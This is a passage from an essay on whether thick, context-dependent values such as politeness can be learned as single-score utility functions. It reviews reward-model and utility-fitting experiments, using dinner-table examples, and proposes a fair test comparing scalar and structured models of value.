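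Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that learning from finitely many examples would be impossible unless learners treated some cases as alike. The count of 2⁹²⁴ functions implies the same. But it doesn't follow that anyone can say in neutral terms what makes those cases alike. A child's brain receives light and sound and produces a judgment about rudeness, so some physical process extends the word to new cases. An observer who did not already know what rudeness was might be unable to see the pattern in the child's judgments.

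McDowell's argument is still a good reason not to expect a short list of neutral features to be enough. But it doesn't show that a machine must care about courage to learn the word. An anthropologist can learn to use "chaste" as a community does by coming to understand why its members value chastity, without valuing it herself. A machine would need some process that extends the concept to new cases as people do, whether or not we call this grasping the point.

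### A bias from pretraining

A defender of utility functions can accept nearly all of this. Every learner needs an inductive bias, including a child at dinner and a system built on a thick model of value, so the need for one isn't an objection to utility functions in particular. The bias can also come from whatever computes the utility function's inputs, rather than from the function itself.

A pretrained language model, which has learned to predict huge amounts of text, is the obvious candidate for learning such a utility. A common kind of reward model starts from such a model and is trained on human comparisons to give each response a single number. That number may carry little information, but the model computes it from representations it formed by reading about people who were thanked, snubbed, thought greedy or forgiven. If those representations place the last pear close to the last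 apple and the refilled buffet further away, a modest number of comparisons could be enough for the model to learn the right scores.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preference-based alignment, provide some support for this. They suggest that decisions alone may contain too little information to reveal evaluative concepts, but that language models might approximate the meaning of many such concepts by imitating human text. They point out that these models can often use evaluative adjectives appropriately and do some basic moral reasoning. They also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models had trouble combining concepts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those failures are weak evidence about current models.

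Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead build this knowledge into a three-stage model of human decisions. The first stage evaluates the options separately under each concept, such as helpfulness or honesty. The second weighs these evaluations against each other where the person does so, and leaves some options unranked. The third chooses an action. This records how much each value counted, which a single learned score doesn't. Judging helpfulness, for example, involves working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action helped. They think treating such a concept as a simple feature hides most of this work. A defender of the single score can reply that a large neural network may do the same work internally before it produces the score.

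Edelman and colleagues object that nobody can verify this, though their complaint is about values written as text. If a system gives harmful advice, its designers can't easily tell whether it misunderstood "helpful", "safe" or the relation between them. They also can't predict from its behavior with two principles what it will do when they add a third. The same problem affects a reward model whose bias comes from pretraining, because the designers didn't choose the bias and can't simply inspect the model to find it.

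But the objection also applies to the phrases that moral graph elicitation collects, because something still has to interpret "leave enough for others" at the buffet. One advantage of the written phrase is that a person can read it and notice that it would permit taking the last dumpling, which they couldn't tell from a score of −1 for taking the last apple.

A defender who relies on pretraining concedes that the utility function doesn't explain how a learner generalises from apples to pears. If the language model's concept of politeness resembles ours, a few comparisons may be enough to turn that concept into a useful score. But the same comparisons might also fit a different concept, such as "sounds apologetic". A score based on that concept would rank every apple example in the training data correctly, but would wrongly favour a guest who apologises while taking the last pear.

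## What experiments with reward models and structured values show

Researchers can check whether a reward model has learned the intended concept by testing it on cases where a mistaken concept would give a different answer. Since 2024, several groups have built tests of roughly this kind. Most study reward models that take a description of the context as input, along with the prompt and response, and give the response a single score. Such a model is a working *U*(*x*, *c*), so we can test whether it has learned how the context matters or has only memorized examples.

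### Same answers, opposite contexts

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) began *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* with the problem that two people who compare the same pair of responses sometimes agree only about 65% of the time. One explanation uses Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic ones, which further information could reverse. The better answer to a question about etiquette, for example, may depend on where the person asking lives. Pitis and colleagues therefore have a person or a model specify the context first, and the reward model then scores responses given that context.

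They prove that the reward model's total error is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging responses in a given context and one from getting the context wrong. We can always make the first part zero by stating in the context which response is preferred. Any model that can read the context will then judge perfectly, but this is the trivial representation again, because whoever wrote the context had to know the answer already.

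Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs to test whether models use context. Each pair has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, and the better response in one context is the worse one in the other. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that covers nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and the one that covers economics is better for a business competition. A model that ignores the context can't do better than chance (50%).

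The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a scenario from which the model had to infer what mattered. The 1,000 test pairs shared no prompts with the training pairs. Pitis and colleagues also tested the models on Multifaceted Bench, another group's dataset, where the context is a system prompt (standing instructions to a language model).

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
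|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B), before training on the pairs | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The last column is the most informative because its contexts came from a different source. Training on the pairs raised accuracy by 21 points on new scenarios of the same kind, but by 11 points on Multifaceted Bench. So a model that outputs a single score can learn to make that score depend on context, and some of what it learns carries over to contexts from another source. The examples were easy by design, though. People agreed with the labels on 97 of 100 criteria and 95 of 100 scenarios, which is far more agreement than we should expect about tact.

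Models also sometimes ignored the context. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad responses higher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still agreed with 86.5% of the original labels in one dataset. Their own trained model agreed with 29.3%, so it mostly reversed its ratings as instructed. But on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, their model agreed with 51.8%, so its ratings didn't consistently match either the original labels or their opposites.

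Another of their experiments measures how much accuracy improves when the context is written with knowledge of the choice. The Chatbot Arena data record which response a person chose but not why. GPT-4 first guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, which raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Most of that gain comes from the context revealing which response the person chose.

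A context inferred from past choices can still be informative if it predicts new ones. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five simulated users. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each user from some of their choices, and the reward model used the profile to predict the user's choices on new prompts. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 76.2% with one based on 32, and 80.3% with the user's true profile. A list of ones and zeros recording the same 32 choices would not have predicted the user's choices on new prompts.

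### Principles absent from training

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) separated training contexts from test contexts more strictly. They wrote 200 principles for judging text, such as preferring clear language without jargon, then trained on 150 and tested on the other 50. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model reads a principle, a prompt and several responses, writes out some reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses.

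The test set had 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 comparisons. The model ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the language model it was built from. A version trained and tested without any principles got 67.4%. That version could still beat chance because some responses are better than others on almost any principle. The 14.5-point gap between it and the full model is a fair estimate of how much the principles helped.

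The labels came from a consensus of four language models, and two people then checked each ranking. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its score of 82.5% partly reflects agreement with itself. The training labels came from a similar procedure, which may also have favoured the trained model. The principles cover content, structure, tone, logic and style, so few resemble courage or politeness.

Yu and colleagues also told the model what to value. This is like telling a newcomer "leave enough for others" and seeing whether he takes the slice at the buffet, which is easier for him than working out the principle by watching dinners. Their test is good evidence that a scalar reward model can apply a new principle, but it did not measure whether the model can discover one.

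People rarely state their principles, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can infer from the prompt which response fits best. The benchmark has sets of four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, the prompt for a terse, formal definition of armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, while the prompt for a chatty one asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 70.0%, and an older one of the same size averaged 64.7%. The model that wrote the prompts had seen all four responses, so its prompts probably make the right answer clearer than a real user's would.

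### Finding the part of the context that matters

In all these tests, someone has already picked out the relevant context. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) left this to the model in *EVALUESTEER*. They created 288 simulated users by combining 18 sets of answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, with 16 sets of style preferences. The model saw a user's profile and two replies to a question, such as whether family is important, and had to pick the reply the user would prefer.

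The best models were right more than 99% of the time when the profile contained only the relevant preferences, but none of the six models reached 75% when it contained everything, including about 200 statements of the user's values. If a user's values favoured one reply and their preferred style favoured the other, the models tended to choose the reply in the preferred style.

The 99% figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given only the relevant information. The drop is still striking, since the full profile contained the same relevant facts as the short one. This supports the critics' view that much of the difficulty is in knowing which inputs matter. It doesn't show that a utility function can't identify those inputs. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

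A model may also use the wrong feature of a relevant context. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that read a user's past comparisons, with the chosen and rejected responses marked, before scoring a new pair. On one dataset, including this history raised a small Qwen model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new data was 53%.

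Wang and colleagues then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, reversing each user's apparent tastes. If the models had inferred those tastes from the history, most of their correct predictions should have changed. On average, only 14% did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing the questions a user had asked before. A model could then use the history to recall the right answers in training without learning what the user liked. Such a model would resemble a menu-indexed utility function, which fits every recorded choice but does not predict the next one.

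Their remedy is to let each past comparison change some of the model's weights directly. Let **k**⁺ and **k**⁻ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, and let **v** be a direction derived from the one that the model associates with high reward. For each comparison, the method updates a weight matrix *W*:

*W* ← *W* + *η* **v**(**k**⁺ − **k**⁻)ᵀ,

where *η* sets the size of the step. A new response then tends to gain reward if it resembles responses the user chose, and to lose reward if it resembles those the user rejected. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the history has to affect the score in the right direction. Accuracy on new data rose from 53% to 75% on that dataset, and swapping the labels now changed an average of 78% of correct predictions. On the other two datasets, the same Qwen model reached 64% and 61%, up from 60% and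 51%.

Both methods give each response one number. They differ in how the user's history can affect that number, so the experiment tests the learner's inductive bias more than utility functions. The models had only about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the users were simulated. A large model might follow the labels without any special update.

Choices alone may also give a model too little information about an unfamiliar kind of person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a test with simulated people whose preferences came from a different distribution from those in training. Both theory and experiment suggested that a model could not adapt to these people from a list of binary choices alone, but could if it also had the time each choice took. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times add information about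 how strong each preference is.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), some reward models receive a rubric as an input and others write their own before giving a score. Anyone can read the criteria, which makes the score easier to audit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward of a response *y* to a prompt *x*:

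*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *s*(*c*ₖ, *x*, *y*),

where *s* is the score on criterion *c*ₖ and *w*ₖ is that criterion's weight. So a rubric keeps some of the structure that critics want, until the last step adds it up.

Suppose a rubric for dinner guests gives 3 points for leaving enough for others, 2 for thanking the host and 1 for waiting until everyone has been served. A guest who only leaves enough for others scores 3, the same as a greedy guest who waits and says thank you. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise rubrics for language tasks for the same reason. They replace the fixed points with a statistical model like those examiners use, which gives more weight to questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. On hard medical and scientific criteria, their method beat a standard training method by 2.8 to 5.6 points.

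But Yazdani and colleagues assume that meeting a criterion is always a sign of higher quality. Thick values often violate that assumption. For example, leaving the last apple is polite only until the host insists that you take it. A rubric can include that exception only if its writer thinks of it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) comes closer to comparing structure with a single number. It reports that language models trained on rubric scores clearly outperformed models trained on Likert scores, which are overall ratings on a fixed scale. A rubric also gives the judge criteria to look for, so the gain might come from this extra information rather than the structure. But information may not be the whole explanation, because rubrics did at least as well as rewards based on a reference answer, which also gives the judge extra information. Neither comparison involved applying a social value to an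 unfamiliar situation.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The reward models above learn to score responses on someone else's behalf. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' own stated preferences fit a utility function. The researchers showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, including "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The model had to choose between the two by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, to reduce the effect of order and to measure how firmly the model held its preference.

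They then gave each outcome *o* an average utility *μ*(*o*) and a variance *σ*²(*o*), and predicted the probability of choosing *x* over *y* as

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers' default was to ask about roughly 9,000 of them.

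The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit was generally better for more capable models, and the largest had preference cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

This is much more than a trivial representation. The construction with ones and zeros would have fitted the random model perfectly, but it would not have predicted choices between new pairs. Here, each outcome keeps the same two numbers whatever it is compared with, so about 1,000 numbers have to account for every choice. Many patterns of choice would have failed this test, as the random model shows. GPT-4o's stated preferences over these outcomes come close to a single ranking.

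Several other results concern more than how models rank outcomes. For larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, which the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee. The researchers also tested whether models value means for the sake of ends. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out and leaves. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

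The experiment with Bob recovers some of the dependence between values that de Font-Reaulx finds missing from utility functions, but only because the researchers supplied the links between work, promotion and burnout. They would not have found those links from the fitted numbers for the four situations alone.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", but their evidence for that is weaker than their evidence for a consistent ranking. Some of the comparisons must have been easy, since almost any system that understands English will rank a kayak above an asteroid impact. The format also left little room for incomplete preferences, because models could not answer "neither". A model that found two outcomes incomparable might choose each half the time, and the fitted utilities would show a tie. Mazeika and colleagues treat firmer choices as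 a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a model that has to choose can do so firmly without having compared the options.

The utilities also predict behaviour only loosely. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, well above what a random choice among many paintings would give.

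For context-dependent values, the main limitation is that the experiment hardly varied the context. The outcomes were single sentences, and each model had to assume its own background. The answers did change with the form of the question. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though models deny valuing one group's lives above another's when asked directly. A function fitted to the forced choices describes only how the model answers that kind of question, and would need another input, such as the form of the question, to predict its direct answers too.

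Mazeika and colleagues accept that encoding absolute duties in a utility function requires "contorting" it with infinite values. They infer that utilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for a complete account of value. Their evidence supports "not sufficient" better than "necessary", because they tested whether utilities fit, not whether another representation would fit better.

### Evidence for structured values

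There is much less experimental evidence about thick models of value. Moral graph elicitation produces a set of criteria and a record of which ones people consider an improvement on others. A natural way to evaluate it is to ask participants whether the process and the result were fair. Fairness is important if the result will guide a system that millions of people use. But even unanimous approval would show only that people endorse the graph, not that a system using it would act well in situations the participants never discussed. For example, every participant might endorse "leave enough for others", and the system might still refuse cake at a buffet that has been refilled.

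To test generalization, researchers could build a graph from one set of dilemmas, have a model apply it to another set, and ask new participants to judge the answers without knowing where they came from. They would also need to give a second model the same criteria as a plain list. If both models did equally well, the links between the criteria would not be improving the answers.

Rule induction is a more mathematical way to learn structured norms. The learner starts with a list of possible rules and uses other people's behaviour to estimate the probability that each is in force. Suppose a newcomer thinks the odds are 10 to 1 against there being a rule against taking the last apple. Guests would leave the last apple half the time without the rule and 95% of the time with it. After six guests have left the last apple, the evidence favours the rule by (0.95/0.5)⁶, or about 47 to 1. The newcomer's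 odds are now 4.7 to 1 in favour, a probability of 82%.

If an apple has a utility of 1 and breaking the rule has a utility of −4, taking the last apple has an expected utility of 1 − 0.82 × 4, or about −2.3, so the newcomer leaves it. The learned rule is now a penalty in a utility function. The structure affects how the newcomer learns and what he can explain to someone else, but his final choice still maximizes a number, so rule induction doesn't clearly favor either side of the dispute. It also works only if the right rule is among the candidates.

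### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments trains a scalar context-conditioned reward and a structured model of value on the same data, from the same base model, and then tests both in new contexts. Yu and colleagues provide a hint, since their reward model's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.9% when they stopped it from writing out its reasoning before scoring. But they had trained it to reason first, so a model trained from the start to give only a score might have been more accurate than 73.9%.

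A fair test would train at least three models:

- a scalar model that learns from people's choices and descriptions of the context
- a scalar model that also reads people's reasons for their choices
- a structured model that receives the same reasons, judges each option under separate concepts such as respect and honesty, and then weighs those judgments.

Without the second model, the structured one could do better only because it has more information. All three should have similar computing power. Their data should also take similar amounts of people's time to collect, since asking for reasons is slower than asking for choices.

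The test contexts should differ from the training contexts in ways that separate the possible rules. If the training data consist of dinners with apples, the test could include cases like these:

| New context | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One pear left | The kind of food | Whether the lesson extends beyond apples |
| Last slice at a refilled buffet | Nobody will go without | Whether the verdict follows the reason |
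| The host insists | Refusing would hurt someone | Whether one consideration can override another |
| Last dumpling, and everyone is full | An empty plate would embarrass the host | Whether the learner notices a different local meaning |
| One apple left, and it is raining | Nothing relevant | Whether the verdict stays the same |

Researchers should hold out whole kinds of context for testing, because a random split would put similar dinners in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by memorizing. They should also use matched pairs, as Pitis and colleagues did, so that a model scores well only if its judgment changes when the relevant fact changes. In the dumpling case, the description would have to include some clue about the custom, because no model can infer from examples about apples what an empty plate means in a household it has never seen.

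The precision of a model's measured accuracy depends more on the number of separate contexts than on the number of comparisons. Ghate and colleagues ran 165,888 comparisons but drew them from only 24 conversations. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of its average accuracy is then about 4 points with 24 contexts (20/√24) and 1 point with 400, however many times the researchers reuse each context.

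People from the relevant community should supply the correct answers, preferably people who wrote none of the training reasons. Labels from a language model would favour whichever system reasoned most like it. Where people disagree, the test should record how many gave each answer, and it should accept "neither is better" as a response. The scalar models could give that response when two scores are close, but close scores might mean either a tie or a gap. Researchers could tell the two apart by slightly improving one option and asking again, as in the small-improvement argument.
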